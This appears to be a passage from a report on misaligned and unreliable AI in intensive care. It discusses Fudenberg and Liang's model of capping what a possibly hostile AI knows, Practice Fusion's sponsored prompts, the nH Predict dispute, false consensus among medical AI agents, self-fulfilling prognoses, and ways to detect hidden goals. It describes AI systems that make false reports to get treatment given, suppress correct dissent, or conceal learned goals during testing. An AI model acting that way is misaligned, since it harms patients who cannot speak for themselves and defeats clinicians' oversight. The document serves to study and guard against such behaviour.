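Fudenberg and Liang propose restricting the information the AI receives, so that it can change treatment for only a limited share of patients. Instead of a marker that splits patients 40 to 60, staff could choose one that identifies slightly under 20% of them. An honest AI can then direct treatment to at most that share of patients, and a hostile one can cause at most the same share to receive it wrongly.

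This works because the staff know that 40% of all patients benefit from treatment. To get the larger group treated, the AI would have to report that at least half of that group benefits. If the group contains more than 80% of patients, half of it is more than 40% of all patients, so the staff would see that the report was false.

The table shows the choices when 40% of patients benefit. The last column follows from Fudenberg and Liang's results if staff weigh the best and worst cases by the probability that the AI is hostile.

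| What the AI receives | Honest AI | Hostile AI | Best choice if the chance of hostility is |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra information | 0 | 0 | Above one-half |
| A marker that picks out just under 20% | +0.2 | −0.2 | Between one-third and one-half |
| A marker that picks out 40% | +0.4 | −0.6 | Below one-third |

The trade-off is simpler when fewer than a third of patients benefit from treatment. A hostile AI then cannot get the larger group treated even with the most useful marker, so each extra patient an honest AI could help is one more that a hostile AI could harm. If 30% benefit and staff will accept wrongly treating at most 10%, they should give the AI information that picks out no more than 10% of patients. When more than two-thirds benefit, staff treat everyone by default, so the same reasoning applies to the risk that the AI will persuade them to withhold treatment.

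The cap gives up the most benefit where staff are least certain. In another example, about a heart procedure, 65% of patients in one group and 52% in another need treatment. The cap would let the AI affect 30% of the first group but only 4% of the second, where an honest AI would be most useful. As staff become more suspicious of the AI, they should therefore limit it in the 65% group first.

Staff who know something about the extra data can do better than the simple cap. Fudenberg and Liang show that when at most a third of patients need treatment, moderately cautious staff should choose data that can prove a patient needs treatment but can never prove that one does not. A hostile AI then does less damage, because some of the patients it selects in order to do harm will need the treatment. If 30% of patients need treatment, giving the AI some such data is worthwhile if the chance that it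 is hostile is below about 71%, compared with 50% under the simple cap.

### Do the assumptions hold in a hospital?

An AI could produce the worst result without being hostile. Suppose its only aim is to increase the number of treatments, perhaps because its maker sells them. With the 40/60 marker, it can get staff to treat either group but not both, because staff would treat everyone only if at least half of all patients would benefit. It would therefore choose the larger group, producing the same false report as the hostile AI. Fudenberg and Liang do not discuss this case, but it follows from their numbers.

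Milder distortions may be worth tolerating. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that it can be rational to delegate particular kinds of decision to a moderately misaligned AI if it is accurate enough or can do enough that people cannot. It compares this to hiring a financial adviser whose fees the client would rather not pay. An AI that found all of the 40% of patients who benefit, but also included 10% who do not, would score +0.3, compared with 0 for ignoring it. However, a client can see an adviser's fees and leave, whereas a hospital would need some idea of how large the distortion was and a sedated patient cannot go elsewhere.

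Staff often do not know the overall rate of benefit. The OVISS rule, for example, could recommend vasopressin far more often than doctors had given it without contradicting any established rate. Without a known rate, the cap on information also fails, because the AI can claim that most of the larger group needs treatment. The hospital would then have to limit the number of treatment changes directly.

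Fudenberg and Liang's scoring also treats inaction as safe. An untreated patient scores 0 even if treatment would have helped, but a patient with sepsis who goes without antibiotics may die. A hospital could adapt the model to life support by making withdrawal the risky action and continued treatment the default. The cap would then limit how many patients could have treatment withdrawn because of an AI's estimate. This default isn't harmless either, because continued treatment has its own burdens.

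The model covers a single decision, so staff never learn from the results. In practice, they might become suspicious after many patients did not improve, if they could recognise improvement. Deliberate tests could also reveal a hidden goal. The model also omits partial alignment, which Fudenberg and Liang leave for future work.

Finally, the cap limits how many patients the AI can harm, but it does not protect the patients in the affected group, and a hospital still has to choose who they are. A hospital that first tried a system on patients without visitors, because nobody would object, would stay within the cap while placing the whole risk on the people least able to report harm.

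### Practice Fusion and the paid prompts

Practice Fusion made electronic health record software that showed prompts to doctors as they treated patients. In January 2020 it agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, the company admitted that it had solicited and received kickbacks from a major opioid company in exchange for using its software to influence prescriptions.

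Practice Fusion asked a drug company for nearly $1 million to create a prompt about pain that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. It told the company that the added prescriptions would earn it a good return. The company's marketing department paid for the prompt and helped design it.

Other parts of the case remain allegations, because the civil settlement involved no finding of liability. The government alleged that drug companies helped choose the guidelines behind prompts, set the criteria for when they appeared, and sometimes drafted the wording. It also alleged kickbacks in thirteen other arrangements. Doctors wrote many prescriptions after seeing sponsored prompts between 2014 and 2019, but the Department's statement gives no estimate of how many they would have written anyway, or how many patients were harmed.

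The statement does not describe the prompts as AI, and the scheme did not need a learned model. Doctors could read every word of a prompt and could usually see the patient data it concerned, but they could not see who had paid for the prompt and why. A model that explained its reasoning perfectly could likewise serve a hidden commercial aim if a sponsor had chosen the guidelines it reasoned from.

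A patient who can talk has some protection against a prompt like this, because she can say that the pain is bearable or that she was once addicted to opioids. A man with severe dementia who grimaces when staff turn him cannot tell them either of these things, so a prompt that encourages treatment of pain may determine whether he is treated.

Like the doctors, the body that certified Practice Fusion's software relied on the maker's word. The government alleged that the company had obtained this official certification by concealing missing features from the body. The criminal settlement required an independent organisation to approve any sponsored prompt before the company could use it, and required the company to publish documents about its conduct.

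### nH Predict and the end of rehabilitation

Practice Fusion admitted its hidden goal, but the two sides in the dispute over nH Predict disagree about what the tool is for. Many older Americans get their public health insurance through private Medicare Advantage plans, which may pay for a stay in a skilled nursing facility after a patient leaves hospital. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, uses nH Predict in managing these stays for UnitedHealth's plans. Patients and the estates of patients who have died sued in November 2023, alleging that the companies breached the insurance contracts by using the tool in place of doctors to deny coverage.

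UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a planning aid that estimates how long a patient will stay, how much function the patient may regain and what support the patient will need at discharge. About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and similar professionals, can approve coverage but not deny it. Only the roughly 122 doctors employed as medical directors can deny it, and the defendants say these doctors do so without relying on nH Predict.

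Even on this account, coordinators use the tool to help set the dates when they review whether a patient still qualifies for coverage, although the companies say that the coordinators' own clinical judgement decides the schedule. The plaintiffs allege much more influence than this, but a short predicted stay could still lead to an earlier review, which could shorten the patient's actual stay.

The court has not yet decided who is right. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue. Those claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

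The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) shows how hard it is for outsiders to establish a tool's goal. In March 2026 the court ordered the companies to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, its development goals, and whether its designers meant it "to supplant physician decision-making". It also ordered them to disclose projected savings on post-acute care, the work of UnitedHealth's internal AI review board, and how they evaluated and paid the coordinators. The records on coordinators could matter a great deal, because if managers judged coordinators by how closely actual stays matched the forecast, a neutral estimate would have become a target. The order lets the plaintiffs look for evidence of this, but the court did not find that it happened.

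The court did not require the companies to produce the tool's source code, data, rules or underlying medical guidelines, because it was not persuaded that these were relevant to the contract claims. It did not decide whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The plaintiffs litigated for more than two years before they obtained an order for the design documents, while a family usually has to respond immediately when coverage ends.

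The same order cites a 2024 US Senate investigation, which reported that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This is a reason to suspect that the tool increased denials, but naviHealth took over the management of these claims at the same time, so its other practices could also explain the rise.

The case had not gone to trial by September 2026. In May, an *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for evidence and for asking the court to certify a class of patients. The court's *Minute Entry* (2026) for 1 September allowed the companies to amend their answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. That month, the insurance industry critic Potter (2026) wrote *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*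 in response to social media posts that presented an AI with a "90% error rate" as breaking news. No court has found that nH Predict has that error rate.

Some of the affected patients lack capacity, and they are at a particular disadvantage. A nursing facility must notify patients when their coverage is ending, but according to UnitedHealth Group, patients receive the detailed explanation only if they appeal. A woman with dementia who still cannot reach the toilet alone may be unable to appeal or to tell anyone why she should. Witnesses also die as time passes. The companies' *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) lists estates or their representatives in place of five of the eight original patients or families, two more than in February.

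### When several AI agents appear to agree

Information can also be lost inside the system before it reaches staff. Some experimental medical systems use several language-model agents, each with a role such as cardiologist or radiologist. The agents give opinions, discuss the case and combine their views into one answer. If the answer is unanimous, a doctor might reasonably think that several specialists have checked each other's work.

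Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, tested whether such checking takes place. They identified ten recurring types of failure in records of the agents' discussions. They then used an automated auditor to look for these failures in the intermediate steps of 14,400 runs on medical test questions, without changing those steps. The runs covered six system designs and several underlying language models.

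The agents repeated their initial views during discussion instead of going back to the evidence in 98.4% of cases. The final answer gave undue weight to an agent's assigned role in 28.8% of cases, went against a correct minority view in 5.1%, and did not account for contradictions in the reasoning in 5.5%. In some cases, several agents chose the same option for incompatible reasons, and the system presented this as a consensus.

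The 98.4% figure is less serious than it sounds, because an agent that was right at the start can repeat itself harmlessly. The suppressed minority views matter more, since the system had produced the correct answer and then left it out. The rates for these rarer failures are approximate, because medical experts who checked 400 of the auditor's verdicts disagreed with 48 of the 200 failures it had flagged and found six failures among the 200 cases it had passed. The tests used benchmark questions, so they do not show how often false consensus would occur on a ward or whether it would change a patient's treatment.

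Suppose a system of this kind assessed the woman in the invented case. One agent might flag that the sedative still in her body makes her poor responses unreliable, while three others predict that she will not recover. If the final summary gives only "poor prognosis", the consultant and her son never learn about the warning, and she cannot wake up to prove the majority wrong. Zhu and colleagues advise clinicians to treat unanimous AI recommendations as preliminary hypotheses, and want systems to show disagreement and unresolved uncertainty. This omission should be easier to fix than a hidden commercial aim, because the system's log already contains the warning.

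## How does AI advice change what clinicians believe?

A hidden aim or a false consensus in an AI system can harm a patient by changing what the staff believe. Good advice should change beliefs, so a doctor may be right to alter a dose after reading a recommendation. But staff may move further towards the system's answer than the evidence justifies, or stop looking for evidence against it, and a sedated patient cannot correct them.

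### Routes of influence

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift towards the first figure they see. If the consultant in the invented case reads "12% chance of recovery" before examining the 71-year-old woman, the consultant's own estimate will probably stay fairly close to 12%, even if the examination is encouraging.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows that the advice is wrong. It can also occur when the machine gives no advice. A nurse who relies on a deterioration alert may take the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient is stable.

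AI summaries can influence what staff believe by leaving out relevant facts. For example, a summary might report that a patient responded poorly without mentioning the sedative that explains why. Every sentence in it can be true, so even a careful reader finds nothing to disagree with. The doctor could discover the omission only by checking the drug chart, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

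Language models can state a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Their answers can also change with the user's stated position or the framing of the question, according to several studies cited in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026). A doctor who asks whether further treatment is futile might therefore get an answer that echoes their own view and count it as a second opinion.

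Over months or years, staff may also lose skills they no longer practise, and with them the ability to notice when the system is wrong.

### Thirty-eight doctors and a mannequin

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested how intensive care doctors respond to dangerous AI advice. In a simulated ward round in London, each of 38 doctors saw six patients with sepsis, one at a time, in a room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher.

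After assessing the patient, the doctor chose how much intravenous fluid and noradrenaline (a drug that raises blood pressure) to give over the next hour. A screen then showed an AI recommendation with four kinds of explanation, and the doctor chose again. The doctor also said whether they would stop a machine from carrying out the recommendation.

The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of using a real AI, and specialists checked that they were credible. Each doctor received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, with doses of one or both drugs that were far too high or too low. For one patient with infected, leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure, the unsafe advice was to increase the noradrenaline dramatically. The first recommendation was always safe, to establish some trust. The researchers told the doctors that the tool had performed well on past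 data but that nobody had tested it prospectively.

Doctors would have stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations. The 92% in the paper's abstract also includes those they would not have stopped but would have referred for a senior opinion. That leaves about six that they would have neither stopped nor referred. Doctors would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, so they did not readily defer to the AI.

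Junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and senior doctors in 28%. Part of the protection therefore depended on a senior colleague being available, which is less certain at night.

Doctors can also be influenced by advice they reject. They changed their prescription in 105 of the 228 cases (46%). Festor and colleagues measured the AI's influence by dividing the change in the doctor's dose by the gap between the doctor's first dose and the AI's. Suppose a doctor plans to give 0.10 units, the AI recommends 0.50, and the doctor settles on 0.18. The doctor has rejected the advice but moved a fifth of the way towards it.

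On this measure, unsafe advice was not significantly less influential than safe advice. Doctors shifted their noradrenaline doses by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe recommendations and 0.01 after safe ones. The doctors who moved most towards unsafe advice tended to ask for senior help, which would probably have corrected many of those doses. But a hospital log that records only whether staff accepted or rejected each recommendation would not show this kind of influence.

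### More looking without more checking

The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for 19 of them. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports that doctors fixed their gaze on the AI screen about 960 times in unsafe cases and 700 times in safe ones. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself.

The explanations were supposed to help doctors judge whether the advice was sound. Doctors fixated on them an average of 94 times in unsafe cases and 75 times in safe ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a real effect. Doctors also did not look back significantly more at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin in unsafe cases. A doctor investigating a strange dose would be expected to recheck the blood pressure or the fluid already given.

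A more favourable reading is that the doctors may have been able to reject an extreme dose from memory, because they had assessed the patient only minutes earlier. To catch a subtler error, they would have needed to go back to the evidence, and the experiment does not show whether they would have.

After the simulation, doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average. Their ratings did not correlate with how much they had looked at the explanations, for any of the four types. High ratings in a staff survey are therefore weak evidence that anyone uses a system's explanations to catch mistakes.

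### The nurse who argued for the AI

Each doctor saw two unsafe cases. In one of them, the nurse followed a script and tried three times to change the doctor's mind about stopping the recommendation. The script covered the technology's benefits, its limitations and the legal position. Thirty-six of the 38 doctors did not change their decision. The other two, both junior, had intended to stop an unsafe recommendation but then accepted it.

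Two doctors are too few to estimate how often this would happen on a ward, but their cases show that a doctor can get the same advice twice, from the screen and from a colleague who believes it. Festor and colleagues suggest that a short briefing on the points the nurse raised might have prevented both changes of mind, but they did not test this.

The overall rejection rate is probably higher than a hospital should expect, because the doses were extreme and the doctors made a single decision about each patient, with no time pressure or competing demands. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of unsafe could have inflated the proportion of doses that doctors stopped.

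### Wrong advice that looks plausible

Doctors find it harder to reject a mistake when it is plausible. In a randomised study published in JAMA in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 US hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when the model also showed an explanation.

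The clinicians also saw deliberately biased predictions, such as a high likelihood of pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. These lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points without an explanation and 9.1 points with one. The explanations highlighted parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, which should have exposed the bias, but the improvement of about two points from adding them was not statistically significant.

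Without explanations, such a model adds 2.9 points when it is sound and subtracts 11.3 when it is biased. By a rough calculation, if these effects held in practice, the model would do more harm than good once its predictions were biased for more than about one patient in five.

Wrong AI advice can mislead even doctors who have been trained to use AI. In a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of such training. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Those doctors scored an average of 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. The trial had no group of untrained doctors, so it cannot show whether the training reduced the effect. ChatGPT-4o is now an old model, but the researchers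 wrote the errors themselves, so a newer model would not have made them easier to spot.

Advice can also help when it prompts staff to examine the patient. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues of an alert system that automatically called a hospital's rapid response team. The automatic calls were associated with more visits by the team and fewer deaths among inpatients, though the association could have other causes. The design is sensible because the team only has to go and see the patient, whether or not it believes the AI's conclusion. The main harm from a false alarm is an unnecessary visit, whereas a false prediction that a patient will never recover is much harder to undo.

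### Losing skill through disuse

The doctors in the simulation could reject an unsafe dose because they knew roughly what such a patient needed. They might lose that knowledge if a system proposed every dose for several years, and younger colleagues might never gain it.

Some of the best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They looked only at examinations done without the tool. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations before the tool was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards.

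The study compared two periods without randomisation, so changes in workload or patient mix could explain some of the fall. The same drop may not occur in intensive care, but the finding is a reason to ask what would happen if closed-loop ventilators failed on a unit where they had managed most patients for years. Staff also need to recognise distress in the faces and movements of patients who cannot speak. They learn this by watching patients, and they would get less practice on a unit that relied on a pain monitor.

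### Predictions that come true because staff act on them

Staff usually discover a mistaken dose when the patient's condition changes. A mistaken prediction of death can be harder to discover because it can be self-fulfilling, meaning that it causes the outcome it predicts. If staff withdraw treatment because of the prediction and the patient dies, the prediction looks correct.

Suppose an AI system flags 100 comatose patients as having no hope of recovery, but 20 of them would recover if treatment continued. Staff withdraw treatment from 90 of the 100, chosen at random, and all 90 die. The table shows what would have happened to each group with continued treatment.

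| | Would recover with treatment | Would die even with treatment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff withdraw treatment | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Staff continue treatment | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Only two of the 100 flagged patients recover, so the hospital concludes that the system was right 98% of the time. The true figure is 80%, because 18 of the 98 patients who died would otherwise have lived, and the hospital counted their deaths as correct predictions.

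*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls a prophecy "transformative" if it changes the outcome and "operative" if it changes only how the outcome comes about. Here, the prediction was transformative for 18 patients and operative for the other 72, changing only how and when they died. Doctors cannot tell from the records which patients were in which group, so the staff cannot learn from their mistakes.

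The ten patients who stayed on treatment provide the only direct evidence about the system. Two of them recovered, which correctly suggests that it was right 80% of the time. But with only ten patients, a different random selection would have had roughly a one in ten chance of including nobody who recovered, and the system would have looked perfect.

In practice, staff tend to continue treatment for the patients who look most likely to recover, so those patients' outcomes are weak evidence about the rest. This weakens one remedy that Prince and colleagues suggest, giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, because the remaining patients are a fair sample only if they resemble those from whom staff withdrew treatment. Prince and colleagues also suggest looking for patients whose doctors continued treatment despite a poor forecast. Those cases are useful,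 particularly if the doctors had reasons unrelated to the patient's chances, such as a family's religious objection to withdrawing treatment.

Doctors' own predictions have the same flaw, so AI did not create the problem. It could make it worse, because many hospitals may use the same system and developers may retrain it on the results. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body:

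1. A model trained on past records gives a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival.
2. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so this patient does not receive it and dies.
3. Other transplant patients are excluded in the same way, and fewer of them survive than before.
4. The developer retrains the model on these deaths, and it now predicts a 0% chance of survival for such patients.

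ECMO may have improved enough to save some of these patients, but the hospital would not find out because it no longer gives them the treatment.

### Accurate models that do harm

After introducing a model, hospitals commonly check whether its predictions are still accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a harmful model can pass this check.

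In one example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model to predict six-month survival and treats only the patients with the best outlook. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst outlook, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is now treating only the patients who do not benefit from it.

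The paper's example has no numbers, so the figures in this table are invented. They show how the example works if half of the patients have fast-growing tumours.

| | Everyone receives radiotherapy | Only patients with slow-growing tumours receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival, slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% |
| Six-month survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
| The model's AUROC | 0.65 | 0.75 |

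AUROC, which here measures how well the model ranks survivors above patients who die, rises from 0.65 to 0.75 only because more patients with fast-growing tumours die. These extra deaths widen the gap between the two groups' outcomes, which makes survivors easier to pick out.

The second common check is calibration, which compares predicted risks with actual outcomes. If a model gives a group of patients a 40% chance of survival, about 40% of them should survive. In the example, the model was calibrated when everyone received radiotherapy. Afterwards, it still predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survive, so calibration at least shows that something has changed.

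Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model's predictions match outcomes both before and after its introduction, the model has not improved those outcomes. For every group of patients, either the treatment did not change or the change made no difference to the outcome. Retraining can also hide harm. In the example, a developer could restore calibration by retraining the model to predict 20%, but the new prediction would then include the harm as though the disease had caused it.

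A helpful model can fail the same accuracy checks. Balcarcel and colleagues describe one that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond to its warnings by giving fluids and a steroid, and the patients' blood pressure stays up. The warnings then look like false alarms, and a hospital that judged the model on accuracy might switch it off.

The meaning of a change in accuracy therefore depends on how staff use the prediction. If staff used to give everyone a beneficial treatment and now withhold it from patients with a poor forecast, a rise in AUROC is a sign of harm. Withdrawing life support because a model predicts a poor recovery from coma comes close to this pattern. If a hospital's recovery model became more accurate after it was introduced, the hospital would have a reason to investigate, although a manager would probably report the change as a success.

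The proofs cover a simplified case in which the model uses one characteristic with two possible values, and doctors treated everyone alike before they had the model. In real intensive care units, doctors already withdraw treatment from some patients, so the records used to build a model may contain self-fulfilling predictions from the start. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also tested a range of plausible treatment effects and found, without extreme assumptions, harmful models whose AUROC stayed stable or rose. This shows that the problem can occur in ordinary conditions, but not how many models in use have it.

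Both papers recommend cluster-randomised trials, in which researchers give the model to some units or clinicians but not others and compare what happens to their patients. The papers share an author, so they are not wholly independent. Balcarcel and colleagues concede that such trials are expensive and slow, and that a model may be out of date before the results arrive.

### Language models as estimators of survival

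Staff and families can now get a survival estimate from a general-purpose chatbot. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues, 2026) tested how good these estimates are. The study gave language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, short written descriptions of patients with one of five types of cancer, based on records from two US sources. The models estimated how long each patient would live, and the study compared the results with those of conventional statistical models trained on the same groups of patients.

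GPT-5.6-Sol came close to the trained models for several cancers. For lung cancer in one group, its estimates were off by an average of 2.35 years, compared with 2.16 for the trained model. For prostate cancer in the same group, the language model did better, with an average error of 5.5 years against 6.6, but an error of that size could still mislead a patient badly.

The language model was worse than the trained models at ranking patients by risk for every cancer in both groups. For prostate cancer, it correctly identified which of two patients would die first 75% of the time, compared with 82% for the trained model. For nearly all the cancers, it also underestimated survival by more the further ahead it predicted, while the trained models' estimates were sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

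When the same question was repeated, predicted survival typically varied by only about three months. A relative who asked three times and got nearly the same figure each time might take the agreement as confirmation, when the model would be repeating the same error. Changing the question can have more effect. Kuo (2026) found that language models' risk predictions for intensive care patients with bleeding in the brain depended on how the researchers worded the prompt.

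The cancer study did not involve comatose patients, and most people with cancer can speak for themselves. But the son in the invented case could type his mother's details into a chatbot before he meets the consultant. If the answer were too pessimistic, he might describe her as unlikely to want further treatment, and the consultant would record this as evidence of her wishes without knowing that a chatbot had influenced it. *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models*, a review of their use in intensive care, puts prognosis in its highest-risk category and would restrict this use to governed research or pilot projects.

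### Forecasts that grow more pessimistic

Intensive care systems usually forecast more than once, and may revise their estimates every few hours. Two studies from autumn 2026 suggest that the later estimates are not better, although staff could reasonably expect them to be.

Yesil Science's *AI swarms overestimate ICU mortality risk* (2026) summarises a study posted on medRxiv in September, before peer review. The study used 1,607 cases from each of two intensive care datasets. Several language-model agents, acting as specialists, estimated each patient's risk of death and could then review and revise the scores. The researchers compared the results with those of a simpler system that combined fixed votes.

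The agents revised their output in 84% of cases in one dataset and 56% in the other. The average risk score rose by 0.081 in the first dataset and 0.054 in the second, or about 8 and 5 percentage points if the scores ran from 0 to 1. Of the 761 revisions that moved a patient across the threshold between predicted survival and predicted death, 757 changed the prediction to death. The revisions did not clearly improve the system's ability to predict which patients would die.

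The written reasons also became more selective. Compared with the simpler system's output, the revised output listed more evidence for its conclusion and was less likely to mention evidence against it, by 22 percentage points in one dataset and 7 in the other. A doctor reading the revised output would find a longer and more persuasive case for a prediction that was no more accurate.

Yesil Science's headline goes a little beyond the figures it reports. The estimates rose, but they became overestimates only if the first scores were not too low. Checking this would require comparing the predicted risks with the proportion of patients who died. The study also used past records, so nobody's treatment depended on the forecasts.

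Zeng and Zhang's October paper supports part of this finding with a different design. They used the records of 2,000 intensive care patients, half of whom later needed a ventilator. At up to four points in the first 24 hours, a language model estimated each patient's chance of needing one within the next day. In one version the model received only the current evidence, and in the other it also received its own previous assessment.

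Giving the model its earlier assessment raised its new estimates by an average of 9.5 percentage points. This made the estimate less accurate in 46% of cases and more accurate in 30%. When the researchers kept the evidence the same and raised the earlier figure they supplied from 10% to 90%, the new estimate rose by 26 points.

The model also responded unequally to signs of deterioration and improvement. Altering the breathing measurements to show a strong deterioration raised the estimated risk by 45 points, while a matching improvement lowered it by only 26. This is partly because an estimate that is already low has little room to fall. After the researchers adjusted for that, the imbalance remained for moderate and strong changes but slightly reversed for subtle ones.

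Warning the model that its earlier assessment might be wrong or out of date slightly reduced the old figure's influence but made the estimates less accurate overall.

Neither study shows that a leading model would become steadily more pessimistic about whether a patient will live. The main model was small and performed barely better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.54. Seven other openly available models also became less accurate on average when they saw their earlier assessments, but none was among the most capable systems now in use. The outcomes were the need for a ventilator and, in a second group of patients, the need for drugs to support blood pressure, rather than survival.

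The mechanism is still worth checking for in any system that reads its own earlier output. Suppose the first forecast for the woman in the invented case is too low because she is still heavily sedated, and the software saves it in her record. It then uses that figure as part of the evidence for its forecasts on the next three days. By the fourth day, the consultant sees four similar estimates and may treat them as separate confirmations, although the first has influenced the other three. The consultant could compare them with a forecast made from the current evidence, with the earlier figures hidden from the software.

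## How can misaligned behaviour be detected?

A consultant who checks a forecast against the patient's condition will seldom discover that the system has the wrong goal. That takes deliberate testing, and the most useful test depends on where the goal came from. If developers chose a bad target, reviewers can find evidence of it by examining the target and how the system handles past patients. A commercial aim may make the system's advice change with something irrelevant to the patient's health, such as who pays. A goal that a model learned in training is the hardest to find because no document describes it.

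| Method | Cause it suits best | What it needs | What it misses | Tried on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examining the training target | Badly chosen target | The maker's reward or training label, and past records | Harms that nobody listed in advance | Clinical models |
| Silent trial | Badly chosen target | Live data, hidden output, later outcomes | The effect of the advice on staff | Clinical models |
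| Paired cases | Commercial aim, or a target that disadvantages a group | Permission to run altered records through the system | Any fact the testers did not vary | General language models given medical cases |
| Unannounced test cases | Behaviour that changes under testing | A safe way to insert fictional patients | Rare behaviour | No known use on clinical AI |
| Alignment audit | Learned goal | Long, repeated access to the model | Goals the model has learned to conceal well | General models |
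| Questioning the model and reading its reasoning | Learned goal | A language model, ideally with its full reasoning | Denial and self-justification | General models |
| Outcome monitoring | Any cause, if the harm is large | Records of many patients | Small harms, and harms to small groups | Clinical systems |

### A badly chosen target: the AI Clinician

Researchers led from Imperial College London published the AI Clinician in 2018. It used reinforcement learning to recommend doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for intensive care patients with sepsis. The model sorted patients into 750 states based on their measurements and chose one of 25 combinations of the two treatments for each four-hour period.

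The AI Clinician earned a positive reward if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care, and a negative one if not. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, defend this target by arguing that survival is what matters to patients. Short-term targets can backfire. For example, doctors often give extra fluid to improve blood pressure and urine output, but the excess may harm organs later.

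Survival is probably a better target than blood pressure, but it is incomplete. A program rewarded only for survival at day 90 receives no penalty for a dangerous dose that the patient happens to survive, no reward for keeping the patient comfortable, and no penalty for prolonging the life of someone who had refused life support. Because a sedated patient cannot object to the treatment as a patient with capacity could, somebody has to compare the reward with everything that best interests covers, which requires the maker to disclose the reward.

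### How the developers scored an untried policy

The AI Clinician's developers reported that it could improve survival before anyone had treated a patient on its advice. They estimated the benefit from old records using weighted importance sampling, the method later used for OVISS.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) explain in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* how little evidence this can leave. In the basic version, each past patient's weight is a product of ratios, one for each treatment period. Each ratio is the probability that the model would choose the treatment the patient received, divided by the probability that doctors would choose it. If the model always picks the same treatment for a given state, a single difference between its choice and the treatment the patient received makes the weight zero, and the patient drops out of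 the estimate.

If doctors agreed with the model half the time and a typical stay lasted 13 periods, only about one patient in 8,200 would match the model's choices throughout. That is two or three of the 19,275 patients in Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis data. More complex estimators keep more of the data, but Gottesman and colleagues judge all of them unreliable for sepsis. Three of those colleagues, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, helped develop the AI Clinician.

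Jeter and colleagues criticised the AI Clinician directly in 2019. They tested a policy of never giving either treatment, and in most of their runs it scored higher than the doctors. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the scoring method discards every patient who received a drug, so the zero-drug policy's score reflects only the healthiest patients. They argued that the AI Clinician could not have benefited from this, because it recommended higher vasopressor doses on average than doctors gave. They also objected that Jeter's team had built a different model, using only 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments.

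That is a reasonable defence of the AI Clinician's recommendations, but the scoring method can still rank a lethal policy above ordinary care. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, another paper on sepsis treatment, makes the same point about any policy of leaving critically ill patients untreated. Doctors almost never leave such patients untreated, so the patients who died under treatment get weights close to zero, and their negative rewards barely affect the average.

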